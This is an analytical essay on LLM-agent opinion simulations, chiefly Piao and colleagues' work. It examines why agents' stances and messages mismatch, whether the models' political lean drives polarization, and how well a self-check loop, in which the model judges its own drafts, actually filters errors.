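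| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

On average, the two stances differed about 3 percent of the time without added pressure and 40 percent with it. Each percentage is based on about 75 turns from 15 debates, and turns in the same debate influence one another, so small differences between models mean little. In some confidential answers, the model explicitly named the pressure, such as a risk to the agent's career. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat these answers as what the model writes when the prompt promises confidentiality, not as its true beliefs.

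This makes an audience a plausible cause of mismatches in simulations of workplaces, parties or families, where agents have something to lose. It's a weaker explanation for Piao and colleagues' results. Their prompts mention a "friend" but no debt, career or grant, and in the debates simply having a reader made little difference. The first supporting messages have no reader. Politeness in public doesn't easily explain the *DEBATE* results either, because the untrained models' private opinions converged more than their public posts.

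### When the text changes the next stance

A mismatch can also start in the text and spread to the label, because the next update prompt includes the agent's supporting message.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025; later published in *PNAS*) showed how strong this influence can be. The researchers had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on a statistical topic. The model then answered four questions about Putin on a seven-point scale. The researchers told it that the questions were an unrelated task and that it should not base its answers on the essay.

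The essays changed the ratings anyway. A favourable essay raised the average rating by 2.2 standard deviations compared with the unrelated essays, and a hostile one lowered it by 1.8. Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are much larger than those in similar experiments with people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people, so the same shift is larger when measured in standard deviations.

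A few replies also contained the kind of mismatch that Piao and colleagues describe. GPT-4o sometimes called Putin a "Slightly to Somewhat Bad" leader, which corresponds to 2.5 on the scale, but gave him 3.5. Lehr and colleagues handled this by averaging the written and numerical answers.

In a second experiment with 900 runs, Lehr and colleagues either ordered GPT-4o to write a favourable or hostile essay, or told it that it could choose but that one kind would be more useful. The gap between the ratings after favourable and hostile essays was 3.2 standard deviations when the model was ordered and 4.2 when it seemed to have a choice. People also tend to shift their attitudes more after writing something they think they chose to write. Lehr and colleagues took the result as evidence of something that functions like a human self. They also had another model rate the essays, and found that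 essay quality didn't explain the difference.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) replied in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the text in the prompt is enough to explain the shift. They repeated the first experiment and added a condition in which the user supplied the essay instead of having GPT-4o write it. The ratings still moved in the direction of the essay, whether the test ran in the chat interface, through the programming interface, or with the whole exchange in a single message.

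That is strong evidence that the shift can occur without the model writing the text itself. It doesn't explain why an apparent choice increased the effect, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the experiment that didn't compare choice with no choice. They argue that models often react to small changes in wording, and that explaining another such reaction doesn't require assuming the model has a self. Lehr and colleagues had also acknowledged that text in the prompt might explain part of their result.

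Both teams found that text in the prompt can change a later rating, and for opinion simulations this matters more than their dispute about a self. If a right-wing agent has accidentally written in favour of the Democrats and the model follows that argument at the next update, the agent's label moves left and the contradiction disappears. The agent then looks consistent, but only because an error has changed its opinion. If the model has a default lean, most of the accidental texts would favour the same side, and the population's opinions would slowly shift towards it.

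The effect may be smaller in practice. In Neuroscience News' *LLMs Mimic Human Cognitive Dissonance*, Mahzarin Banaji, one of the researchers, says the Putin essays were about 600 words long. A supporting message has about 50. GPT-4o also had no assigned opinion of Putin, whereas Piao and colleagues' agents do have an assigned opinion, and the prompt repeats it just before the supporting message.

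### An experiment to separate the causes

Piao and colleagues' paired experiment separates drift from the influence of opponents, but every pair had the same wording and the same order of fields. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the related problem of distinguishing interaction from bias. To separate the causes of self-inconsistency, a researcher could vary three things independently in the opinion update:

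- the stance, with all five categories;
- the order, with either the stance or the reasons first;
- the wording, with either "Have you been persuaded" or a neutral question about the agent's current position.

This gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations. For a given stance, the supporting message and the friend's message should be the same in all four versions, and people should check beforehand that both messages fit that stance. Otherwise, an error from an earlier call could enter the test. The original prompt includes an instruction to put the stance "in the first line", so the reasons-first version would have to drop that instruction as well as reverse the fields. The researcher would then count unsupported changes of stance and have a reader who can't see the labels classify the reasons.

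| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Default lean | One side makes more errors with every wording and order, and the direction reverses in a model with the opposite lean |
| Wording | The neutral question reduces errors on both sides |
| An unlucky first label | Putting the reasons first reduces unsupported changes of stance |
| Text in the record | In an extra condition, replacing the supporting message with one for the other side moves the stance towards it |

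Another condition could replace the real parties with invented ones. If associations with the parties' names cause the gap between the camps, the gap should shrink. If it stays the same, the values in the messages are a more likely cause.

The experiment would be small by the standards of these simulations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 3 to 6 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, a comparison needs about 750 replies on each side. Each wording appears in ten of the 20 combinations, so comparing the wordings overall would take 75 replies per combination, or 1,500 in total. The same replies could also be used to compare field orders.

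But an overall comparison could miss the most likely pattern. If vague wording mainly lets the model's default lean influence replies more, it will increase mismatches among right-wing agents and barely affect left-wing ones. Detecting the same difference within each stance would take about 375 replies per combination, or 7,500 in total.

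## What happens when the agent is asked to check its own message?

Piao and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. Their remedy, which they call self-regulation, checks the finished output regardless of what caused the error. After the model produces output for an agent, a second prompt shows the same model that output and asks whether it fits. If the model answers no, the program discards the output.

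### The procedure

For each output, the program runs a short loop:

1. It sends the ordinary prompt, and the model writes a message or picks a new stance.
2. It sends a question about that output, which the model must answer with "yes" or "no" only.
3. After a yes, it saves the output and moves on.
4. After a no, it discards the output and goes back to the first step.
5. Once the agent has used up its retries, it stays inactive for that part of the round.

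The limit was 10 retries in the runs where Piao and colleagues counted them. The question depends on what the model has just produced.

| Output | What the check prompt contains | Question, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting message | The message and the agent's stance | Can you determine your stance from the message? |
| Persuasive message | The message and the agent's stance | Is the message persuasive enough to bring your friend to that stance? |
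| Opinion update | The old stance and reasons, the messages received and the new stance | Is your change of stance plausible and valid? |

For persuasive messages, the check gives the model the stance that the ordinary prompt leaves out. The supplement prints no separate prompt for rewriting, so a retry apparently uses the ordinary prompt again. If so, the model isn't told what was wrong with its last attempt, and any improvement has to come from selecting among fresh drafts rather than revising a bad one.

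Piao and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Albert Bandura, whose *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation* (1991) describes people as regulating themselves by monitoring what they do, judging it against personal standards and their circumstances, and reacting emotionally to that judgement. The loop has rough counterparts to the monitoring and judging, with the recorded stance as the standard. In place of the emotional reaction, the program generates another draft. The analogy isn't evidence that the check works. Whether it works depends on how often the model rejects bad drafts and how often it rejects good ones.

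### When a filter like this works

Let *m* be the chance that a draft is mismatched, *d* the chance that the check rejects a mismatched draft (the detection rate), and *f* the chance that it rejects a sound one (the false-alarm rate). A draft is mismatched and accepted with probability *m*(1 − *d*), and sound and accepted with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*). The mismatched share of the accepted messages is therefore

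*m*(1 − *d*) / [*m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)].

This example uses invented numbers, *m* = 0.2, *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1. Of 100 drafts, 20 are mismatched, and the check accepts 8 of them. It also accepts 72 of the 80 sound drafts. The mismatched share therefore falls from 20 percent of drafts to 10 percent of accepted messages (8 of 80).

The table keeps *m* at 0.2 and varies the other two. These numbers are also illustrative.

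| Detection rate *d* | False-alarm rate *f* | Drafts rejected | Mismatched share of accepted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 66% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 54% | 30% |

If *d* and *f* are equal, the check rejects mismatched and sound drafts at the same rate, and the share stays at 20 percent. If the model rejects sound drafts more often than mismatched ones, checking makes things worse. The number of rejections doesn't show whether checking helps. The filter in the third row rejects two thirds of all drafts and works fairly well, while the one in the last row rejects about half and does harm.

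The formula assumes that drafts are independent, so each retry has the same chance of a mismatch whatever happened before. Under that assumption, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version. If *s* is the chance that a draft is accepted and *a* the chance that it is both accepted and correct, then the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most *N* drafts is

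(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*].

In the first example, *a* = 0.72 and *s* = 0.80. An agent allowed one draft produces a sound, accepted message 72 percent of the time. This rises to 86 percent with up to two drafts and 89 percent with up to three, but never passes *a*/*s*, which is 90 percent. More retries make an agent less likely to end up inactive, but they don't make an accepted message more likely to be sound. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Resampling can't lower the chance that a wrong program passes, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power is available.

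Independence is a strong assumption. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, Llama-3-8B solved problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96 percent of them. Given the measured solve rate for each problem, the figure is only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Agents could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose one agent in five has a record that leads the model to write for the wrong side every time, and the other four never do. The mismatch rate in first drafts is still 20 percent, and *d* and *f* can stay at 0.6 and 0.1. But every retry by a stuck agent produces another mismatched draft, and with 10 retries more than 99 percent of these agents will eventually get one accepted (1 − 0.6¹¹). About 20 percent of the final messages are then mismatched, the same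 as with no check. With no retries, 60 percent of the stuck agents would have gone inactive. Stroebl and colleagues saw a milder form of this in code, where the tasks that needed more attempts were also more likely to produce wrong programs that passed. Once they included a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### How often the model rejected its own output

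Piao and colleagues counted how often the check led to a retry on five issues: party support, the abortion ban, gun control, Obamacare and education reform. Opinion updates were the step retried most often on every issue. On average, more than 60 percent of them failed the check. On party support, an agent needed more than four retries per update.

They read these figures as error rates and conclude that updating an opinion is the hardest task in the simulation for a language model. But a rejected update is an error only if the check was right to reject it. A 60% rejection rate would fit either a model that makes unsupported changes most of the time (*m* = 0.65, *d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.04) or one that rarely does so but rejects most of its sound decisions (*m* = 0.05, *d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.58). In the paired experiment, agents on the right crossed to the left only "occasionally", so it is hard to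 believe that most updates were badly wrong. Telling the model that its standpoint has changed could also make it more likely to answer no, even when the update is sound.

If every draft independently had a 60 percent chance of rejection, the average update would need about 1.5 retries. To average four with a limit of 10, the model would have to reject about 82 percent of drafts, and roughly one update in nine would run out of retries. So either party support drew many more rejections than the average issue, or the rejections were concentrated among particular agents that kept failing. Knowing how many agents reached the limit would help to distinguish these explanations.

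Retries also increase the number of model calls. An update with four retries takes five drafts and five checks, or ten calls where the original simulation needed one. At that rate, 1,000 agents over 40 rounds would need about 400,000 calls for opinion updates alone, up from 40,000.

### The effect on the self-inconsistency rate

With the check in place, the self-inconsistency rate (the average distance agents move after a message from a like-minded agent) fell by between 9.4 and 52.2 percent, depending on the issue. These reductions are relative, so a rate of 0.18 would drop to 0.16 with the smallest and 0.09 with the largest. Piao and colleagues describe the problem as "largely mitigated", which is reasonable for the largest reduction but too generous for a reduction of 9.4 percent.

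The filter formula can be used to estimate the detection rates those percentages require. When mismatches are rare, filtering multiplies their share by roughly (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate was 0.6, because most of the rejected updates were sound, a 9.4 percent reduction needs a detection rate of only 0.64, so the model would have rejected bad updates only slightly more often than good ones. A 52.2 percent reduction needs a detection rate of 0.81. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the required detection rates are 0.18 and 0.57. These estimates are rough because the percentages are reductions in a rate that counts steps on the scale, not mismatches. An agent that runs out of retries presumably also keeps its old stance, which lowers the rate without improving the output.

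The direction of the remaining moves affects the population more than their number does. The transition matrices in the supplement show that the check mostly suppressed the agents' tendency to move left.

### The effect on whole populations

The check removed the left-leaning camp's lead on all three main issues and made the two camps about the same size. The populations still polarized, and a run with 2,000 self-checking agents discussing the abortion ban split into two camps as well. The check also reduced the imbalance in the populations run with GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama-3.

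A check that removes half of the drift or less can still restore the balance if it blocks more errors in one direction than in the other. In a simplified example with no neutral agents, 2 percent of right-leaning agents cross to the left by mistake in each round, and 1 percent of left-leaning agents cross to the right. The camps stop changing size when the two flows are equal, which happens when the left has two thirds of the agents. If the check halves both error rates, the population reaches the same split more slowly. But if it blocks half of the leftward crossings and none of the rightward ones, both rates are 1 percent and the camps settle at equal size, even though the total error rate has dropped by only a third. Equal camps therefore suggest that the check blocked errors unevenly, unless the runs ended before a slower drift had time to show.

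Piao and colleagues also compared how fast the populations polarized. They measure the level of polarization as the average distance from neutral,

*s*_pol = Σ_k |*k*| × *f_k*,

where *f_k* is the share of agents with stance *k*, from −2 to +2. The result lies between 0 and 2, and the usual starting distribution scores 0.8. Speed is the change in this level over five rounds. On party support, polarization grew slightly faster without the check. On gun control it grew slightly faster with it. On the abortion ban, the checked population was faster at first and the unchecked one later. From these small and inconsistent differences, they conclude that the model's political bias barely affects the speed.

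The measure has a weakness as evidence of polarization because it ignores which side an agent is on. A population split evenly between far left and far right scores 2, and so does one in which everybody is on the far left. The unanimous flat-Earth run would also score 2, although Piao and colleagues rightly call its outcome a consensus. Similar speeds show that agents left the middle at a similar pace, but not whether they went in one direction or two. The distribution over the five stances is better evidence here.

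### The comparison with real opinion

Piao and colleagues collected eight distributions of political opinion to see whether the balanced populations looked realistic. They took some from open data and estimated others from published figures. Cut-offs between moderate and strong opinions differ between sources, so the team compared only the three camps.

| Human data | Left | Neutral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
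| Facebook, politics | 41% | 13% | 46% |
| Twitter, politics | 69% | 12% | 19% |
| Reddit, politics | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Twitter, gun control | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| Twitter, abortion | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| US election survey 2020, party | 35% | 34% | 32% |
| US election survey 2020, ideology | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Political blogs | 49% | 3% | 48% |

Piao and colleagues then matched the self-checking populations with the three Twitter datasets, one for each main issue. The average difference was 0.21, compared with 0.45 between the human datasets themselves. They take the smaller figure as a sign of strong similarity between agents and people.

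The supplement gives no formula for "difference", but summing the absolute gaps between two datasets' shares in the three camps, then averaging over all 28 pairs of human datasets, reproduces the 0.45. This measure runs from 0 to 2, so a difference of 0.21 means that about one agent in ten would have to change camps to match the human data.

The 0.45 is a weak benchmark for judging how close that result is, because it compares Reddit users with political blogs and party preference with views on abortion. A simulation can easily beat it. Someone who guessed 45 percent left, 10 percent neutral and 45 percent right for every issue, without a simulation, would score 0.25 against the same three datasets.

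The Twitter data chosen for comparison on party support also count against the claim that balanced camps are more realistic, because the left outnumbers the right by about 50 percentage points. The original, left-skewed population might match these data better than the balanced one, but Piao and colleagues report the distance from the human data only for populations with the check, so the two can't be compared. Most of the other datasets show camps of similar size and support the claim better.

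### Whether the default lean causes the polarization

Piao and colleagues infer from the balanced runs that polarization among agents is "not due to the inherent bias of LLMs" and results from free interaction. They reason that the bias can't be the cause because the populations still polarize after the check removes it.

A good argument for their view doesn't depend on the check. A default lean pulls every agent the same way, so it can explain why one camp is bigger than the other. It can't by itself make two camps move apart, because a pull to the left brings agents on the right closer to those on the left. The Llama-3 runs fit this, since their lean was reversed and they also polarized.

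The inference from the check is weaker, because it is sound only if the check removed the model's lean. The supplement calls the checked populations "debiased", yet at least 47.8 percent of the self-inconsistency rate remained on every issue. Two camps of equal size show that errors in the two directions roughly cancelled out, which can happen while the model still has a lean. The inference also assumes that the check does not itself affect polarization. If the model tends to reject an agent's move towards the other camp as implausible, the check will help to keep the camps apart.

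"Inherent bias" can also mean a tendency to move away from neutrality in either direction. GPT-3.5 might do this whenever a prompt describes someone who cares about politics, and checking whether a message fits a stance might not prevent it. A simple control would be to run the update prompt for 40 rounds with no messages from other agents. If the neutral agents still moved away from neutrality, interaction wouldn't be the reason. The paired experiment doesn't settle this, since every receiver in it reads a message.

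Other simulations cast doubt on whether free interaction is enough. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) put agents into two communities with opposite starting opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. With five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38 and 55 percent of its original size. The gap stayed open only when the prompt gave the agents confirmation bias. When an agent with a strong opinion faced a hostile neighbour, its opinion did not move further from the neighbour's with any of the models.

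The results may disagree because Yang's agents had a fixed network, while those of Piao and colleagues could drop partners they didn't like. When Piao and colleagues removed that choice, by keeping the initial network or pairing agents at random, one camp grew to about 75 percent of the population. Two lasting camps therefore seem to form in their simulation because agents can choose their partners, which is a narrower claim than one about free interaction in general. The two studies also used models several generations apart.

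A default lean can still have a large effect on where opinions go. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had agents from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families exchange posts on contested topics, converted the posts into numbers between −1 and 1, and tested which equation best predicted the results. In one version, the vector of opinions *z* changes according to

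*z*(*t* + 1) = λ_avg *W z*(*t*) + λ_0 *z*(0) + λ_b *b*.

The first term averages an agent's opinion with those of its neighbours, using the weights in *W*. The second pulls the agent back to its own starting opinion, and the third pulls every agent towards a single opinion *b* that depends on the model and the topic. The three λ weights sum to 1. Adding the third term cut the cumulative error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* also uses a Bayesian model to estimate separately the influence of the other speaker and of several biases, and describes cases in which the biases dominate.

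These equations allow a more direct test than comparing runs with and without the check. Yang starts the same population several times with different average opinions and plots the final average against the initial one. A slope near 1 means the agents are averaging one another's views, and a slope near 0 means the group ends up at the model's own view wherever it began. On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, the slope was close to 1 for all four models tested, and their own views shifted the result by at most 1.5 points out of 100. On whether the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 moved the group about 46 points towards rejecting the claim, DeepSeek moved it 18 points, and Gemini hardly moved it at all.

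In one run, Piao and colleagues raised the initial share of neutral opinions from 40 to 80 percent, but both distributions had equal numbers on the left and right. Running populations that start with a clear majority on one side, with and without the check, would show how much of the lean the check removes.

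## What does the self-check miss?

Only one of the self-check's three questions, the stance question for supporting messages, covers whether a text fits the agent's stance. The persuasion question covers how convincing a persuasive message is, and the update question covers whether a change of mind is believable. The model judges its own output in each case, and Piao and colleagues report no test of how often a "no" is correct.

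### Three questions with different standards

A message can fit its stance and still fail the persuasion question. "I vote Republican because my family always has" obviously comes from a Republican, but it would persuade hardly anyone. If the model rates it unconvincing, the program discards it and counts it as a self-inconsistency error.

The update question is leading. It begins "You have been persuaded to change your standpoint", names the old and new stances, and asks the model to "reconsider" whether the decision is plausible and valid. Hao and colleagues found that explicitly asking models to reconsider made them change more of their answers to science questions, so the word "reconsider" alone may cause some of the rejections.

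The printed prompt also has no version for an agent that kept its stance. If the program uses the prompt anyway, it describes a Republican supporter as having changed from supporting the Republicans to supporting the Republicans, and "no" is a reasonable answer. If the program skips the question for such agents, every rejected update must have been a change of stance. The model rejected more than 60 percent of updates on average, so in the paired experiment the self-inconsistency rate without the check would have been at least about 0.6. That rate is hard to reconcile with agents changing sides only "occasionally".

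The questions use different standards, so the rejection rates can't show that updating an opinion is the hardest step for the model. Similarly, if a teacher marks one class on spelling and another on originality, the failure rates can't show which class is weaker.

The update question also leaves out the agent's new reasons, which most need checking. These reasons become the agent's next supporting message, so nearly all the supporting messages in a 40-round run go unchecked unless the program also asks the stance question about them. The supplement doesn't specify whether it does. The published right-wing agent that recalled a tweet about the Republicans and then preferred the Democrats would pass the check, because the prompt would show only that a right-wing agent had stayed on the right.

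### Rejections and repairs

The article also reports that after 99.71 percent of exchanges between agents of the same camp, the agent ended up in its own camp or neutral. This seems to contradict the 60 percent, but the two figures probably describe different systems. Rejections can be counted only when the check is on, and the count covers five issues that match those of the paired experiment. The 99.71 percent appears beside the measures for the networked runs, and Piao and colleagues don't state whether the agents in those runs checked their output.

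The figures also count different things, since rejections apply to drafts, while the 99.71 percent describes agents' final stances. An agent that moves from the right to neutral after a conservative message counts towards the 99.71 percent, even though two of the four published update errors are moves of this kind. If the figure comes from the checked populations, it also includes agents that kept their stance because they ran out of retries.

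If 0.29 percent of first drafts in the paired experiment crossed to the other camp, as in the networked runs, crossings would make up at most half a percent of the rejections (0.29 out of 60). Most rejected drafts would be smaller moves or no move at all. But even at that rate, an agent with one like-minded exchange per round would have about an 11 percent chance of crossing at least once in 40 rounds (1 − 0.9971⁴⁰).

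A rejection is useful only if something better replaces the draft. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, separates the ability to spot wrong answers from the ability to correct them. If a check replaces a share *g* of drafts, the share of sound drafts changes by

*g* × [*e* × *r* − (1 − *e*) × *h*],

where *e* is the share of replaced drafts that really were bad, *r* is the chance that the replacement for a bad draft is sound, and *h* is the chance that the replacement for a sound draft is bad. The two invented cases below both have a rejection rate of 60 percent and a check that catches 90 percent of bad drafts. For simplicity, each rejected draft gets one replacement, which the program accepts unchecked.

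| Per 100 updates | Most drafts are bad | Most drafts are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Bad first drafts | 65 | 5 |
| Drafts replaced | 60 | 60 |
| Bad drafts replaced by sound ones | 20.5 | 4.3 |
| Sound drafts replaced by bad ones | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Net gain in sound updates | 19.5 | 1.5 |

In one of Sethi's experiments, a small model worked through household tasks in a text game, and a check scored each attempt by whether the model gave the same answer to reworded prompts. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 99 percent of the time, yet the model solved the same 11 of 30 tasks with the check as without it. In a longer version of the experiment, the model succeeded in 33 of 90 attempts either way, but used 4.32 times as many model calls with the check.

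These checks compared several answers instead of asking the model for a verdict, so the results don't carry over directly. Sethi also found that three checks replaced none of 60 answers to maths problems, and recommends that researchers always report how often a check intervenes. Piao and colleagues report this, but not how many of the interventions turned a bad update into a good one.

### Lowering the score without reading anything

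A rule that ignored every message could match the reported drop of 9.4 to 52.2 percent in the self-inconsistency rate. Suppose that whenever an agent picks a new stance, the program tosses a weighted coin and, with probability *v*, restores the old one. Every entry *P*(*k*, *k*′) off the diagonal of the transition matrix shrinks to (1 − *v*)*P*(*k*, *k*′). The vetoed share moves to the diagonal, where the distance |*k* − *k*′| is zero. The new rate is

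*s*_new = [ Σ_k Σ_k′ (1 − *v*) *P*(*k*, *k*′) × |*k* − *k*′| ] / 5 = (1 − *v*) *s*.

The rate falls by exactly *v*. Randomly vetoing 52.2 percent of changes would match the best result in the article, and vetoing every change would give a perfect score of zero, but neither would improve any message.

In the real procedure, a rejected agent writes a new draft instead of keeping its old stance, so it can still change its stance on a later try. This weakens a blind veto only slightly. If a share *c* of drafts change the agent's stance, a coin rejects only those drafts, each with probability *v*, and retries are unlimited, then the rate of stance changes falls by *v*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *cv*). With *c* = 0.15 and *v* = 0.5, the rate falls by 46 percent, compared with 50 percent if rejected agents kept their old stance.

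Because retries are limited, even rejections that have nothing to do with the stance can lower the rate. If the model rejects every draft with the same probability *q*, a share *q*¹¹ of agents fail on the first draft and all ten retries, so they keep their old stance. At *q* = 0.82, agents would need about four retries per update (party support needed slightly more), and the rate would fall by 11 percent. That is more than the smallest reduction Piao and colleagues report. Random rejections are unlikely to explain the largest reduction, because *q* would have to be about 0.94 and agents would need about seven retries per update.

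The direction of the rejected changes is better evidence that the model wasn't rejecting them at random. Random rejection would reduce leftward and rightward moves by the same proportion, so it would slow the drift to the left without stopping it. The actual check mainly blocked moves to the left, and the two camps ended up about equal.

But the update prompt names both stances, so a rule could have the same effect using the labels alone, for example by rejecting every move to the opposite camp. A researcher could test whether the messages matter by replacing the received messages with ones that argue for the other side and rerunning the check. If the model still rejects the same changes, its decisions don't depend on whether the messages justify them.

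A rule against all opinion changes would also block real persuasion, which the simulation is meant to study. The paired experiment can't detect this problem because it scores every change as an error.

### Agents that run out of retries

If an agent keeps its old stance after reaching the retry limit at an opinion update, the data look the same as if it had read the messages and remained unconvinced.

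How much this matters depends on whether the same agents get stuck each time. If one update in nine ended this way and the failures were spread evenly, each agent would lose four or five of its 40 rounds, and opinions would change a little more slowly. If the same agents failed every time, a ninth of the population would never change their opinions, whatever they read. Yang saw the effect of immovable agents when a prompt gave them confirmation bias, and the gap between two opposed communities stayed at 102 to 109 percent of its original size. Agents stuck at a retry limit could also keep a gap from closing, and a researcher might mistake their failed updates for conviction.

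An inactive agent sends nothing at the persuasion step. Piao and colleagues found more errors among agents on the right, so a check that works well could make them inactive more often. If 2 percent of 400 left-wing agents and 10 percent of 400 right-wing agents ran out of retries (invented figures), the others would receive 392 left-wing messages and 360 right-wing ones. Every message would fit its sender, but the conversation would still lean left. Survey researchers call this problem nonresponse and report who failed to answer. A simulation's report could likewise list inactive agents by stance and step.

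### When the writer is also the judge

Whether a self-check can work depends on how well a model judges text compared with how well it writes it. A model's judgements often disagree with what it writes, which researchers call the generator-validator gap. The idea goes back to *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), which opens with the example of ChatGPT answering "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

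Li and colleagues point out that if consistency is measured by asking a model whether its own answer is correct and counting how often it replies "yes", a model that always replies "yes" will score 100 percent. They fixed this in two ways. In some tasks, they asked the model for a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one, so that a consistent judge had to accept the first and reject the second. In others, the judge had to choose between two options in random order. A judge that always gives the same reply scores about 50 percent on either version.

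One of the six tasks resembles a political simulation. The model had to write as a given persona about a topic that favored the opposing view. For example, it might write as an advocate for gun control about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The same model then read the text and chose which of two personas was more likely to have written it.

| Model | Arithmetic | Question answering | Writing as a persona | Average of all tasks |
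|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.7% | 89.6% | 79.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 95.3% | 52.0% | 75.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 84.4% | 86.9% | 68.0% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca-30B | 53.9% | 79.9% | 49.0% | 59.9% |

GPT-4's 52 percent on the persona task is close to chance, but it doesn't show whether the writer or the judge was at fault. In the example Li and colleagues print, the supposed gun-control advocate writes that the right to bear arms is critical, and the judge correctly attributes the text to a Second Amendment advocate. Their separate scores for Alpaca-30B also suggest that the writing was at fault, since the model was right 82 percent of the time as a judge but scored only 42 percent as a writer.

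The best argument for the self-check is that a model can be better at judging drafts than at writing them. The check depends on this difference, because a model that agreed with all its own drafts would never reject one. The check also needs no human labels, training or second model, and a draft that passes the first time requires only one extra call with a one-word answer. Almost any model should be able to detect that "I strongly support the Democratic party" doesn't come from a neutral agent. Piao and colleagues claim only that agents can recognise and fix "glaring inconsistencies", which is a fair description of what such a check can do.

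Their questions have the loophole that Li and colleagues closed, since "yes" always means "accept". A researcher could easily close it by taking 100 messages that people have read and matched to a stance, then naming the right stance in half of the questions and the opposite one in the rest. Counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately would give the detection and false-alarm rates, which can't be worked out from the rejection counts.

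Newer models may be better judges. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark built on unsolved questions, found that models' ability to assess answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them. However, OpenAI's o3 was a stronger validator than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was better at producing answers. In one comparison, the benchmark's automatic validator passed 12 percent of a model's answers, while human reviewers passed 4 percent. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links this kind of error, accepting a false statement as true, to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what it reads.

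Judging its own text may make the model more lenient. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites, reports this bias. If GPT-3.5 shares it, it will judge the supporting and persuasive messages it has just written too leniently. The update prompt shows it a new label but no new text, so it has less to favour there. This could partly explain why updates failed most often, regardless of how hard they are.

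Mistakes that the writer and the judge share are harder to detect than ordinary slips. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are mismatched. Ten result from unlucky word choices, and the model catches 95 percent of these on a second reading. The other ten come from an association that the model has in both roles, such as treating "the party with better economic policies" as the Democrats, and it catches only 10 percent of these. On average, 9.5 of the 20 mismatches remain, and nine of those are of the shared kind. Asking the same model again would remove few of them, and an audit of the accepted messages by that model would miss most of them too.

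Using a different model as the checker won't necessarily catch more errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested ways to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones without an answer key. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Over 14 pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate, the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.774 on average, and two measures taken from the second model scored 0.761 and 0.737. Results varied widely between pairs. When Mistral-7B checked OLMo-7B, the better of its two measures scored 0.883, against 0.774 for OLMo's own uncertainty. When Llama-3-8B checked Qwen-7B, Qwen's own uncertainty scored higher, at 0.823 against 0.748.

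### Fitting reasons, sound reasons and real reasons

The self-check tests only whether an agent's message fits its stance. A researcher may also want to know whether the reasons in the message are sound and whether they produced the stance, but the self-check doesn't test either.

An agent on the right could write that it supports the Republicans because they created Medicare. The message fits its stance, so it passes the stance question, but the claim is false, since a Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed Medicare into law. If the model believes the claim, asking it whether the claim is true won't catch the error either. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a model as consistent if, as a judge, it accepts exactly the answers it takes to be valid and, as a writer, it produces only those. The definition doesn't require the answers to be true. Li and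 colleagues likewise warn that a model can be consistent when writer and judge are both wrong, although in their question-answering task the consistent answers scored about 10 percent higher than the inconsistent ones.

An agent can also fit its stance and still be unrealistic. Nudo and colleagues found that agents with more background information matched their camp more reliably but also became more partisan than the people they imitated. The stance question could have a similar effect, because drafts with an easily recognised stance are more likely to pass. A blunt endorsement of the Republican Party, for example, is more likely to pass than a conservative's mixed feelings about it. The supporting messages that reach other agents may then be more partisan than the model's first drafts.

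Rereading can't show whether the reasons caused the stance. In an opinion update, the agent normally writes the label before the reasons, and another draft in the same order doesn't change that. The update question can't help either, because its prompt omits the new reasons.

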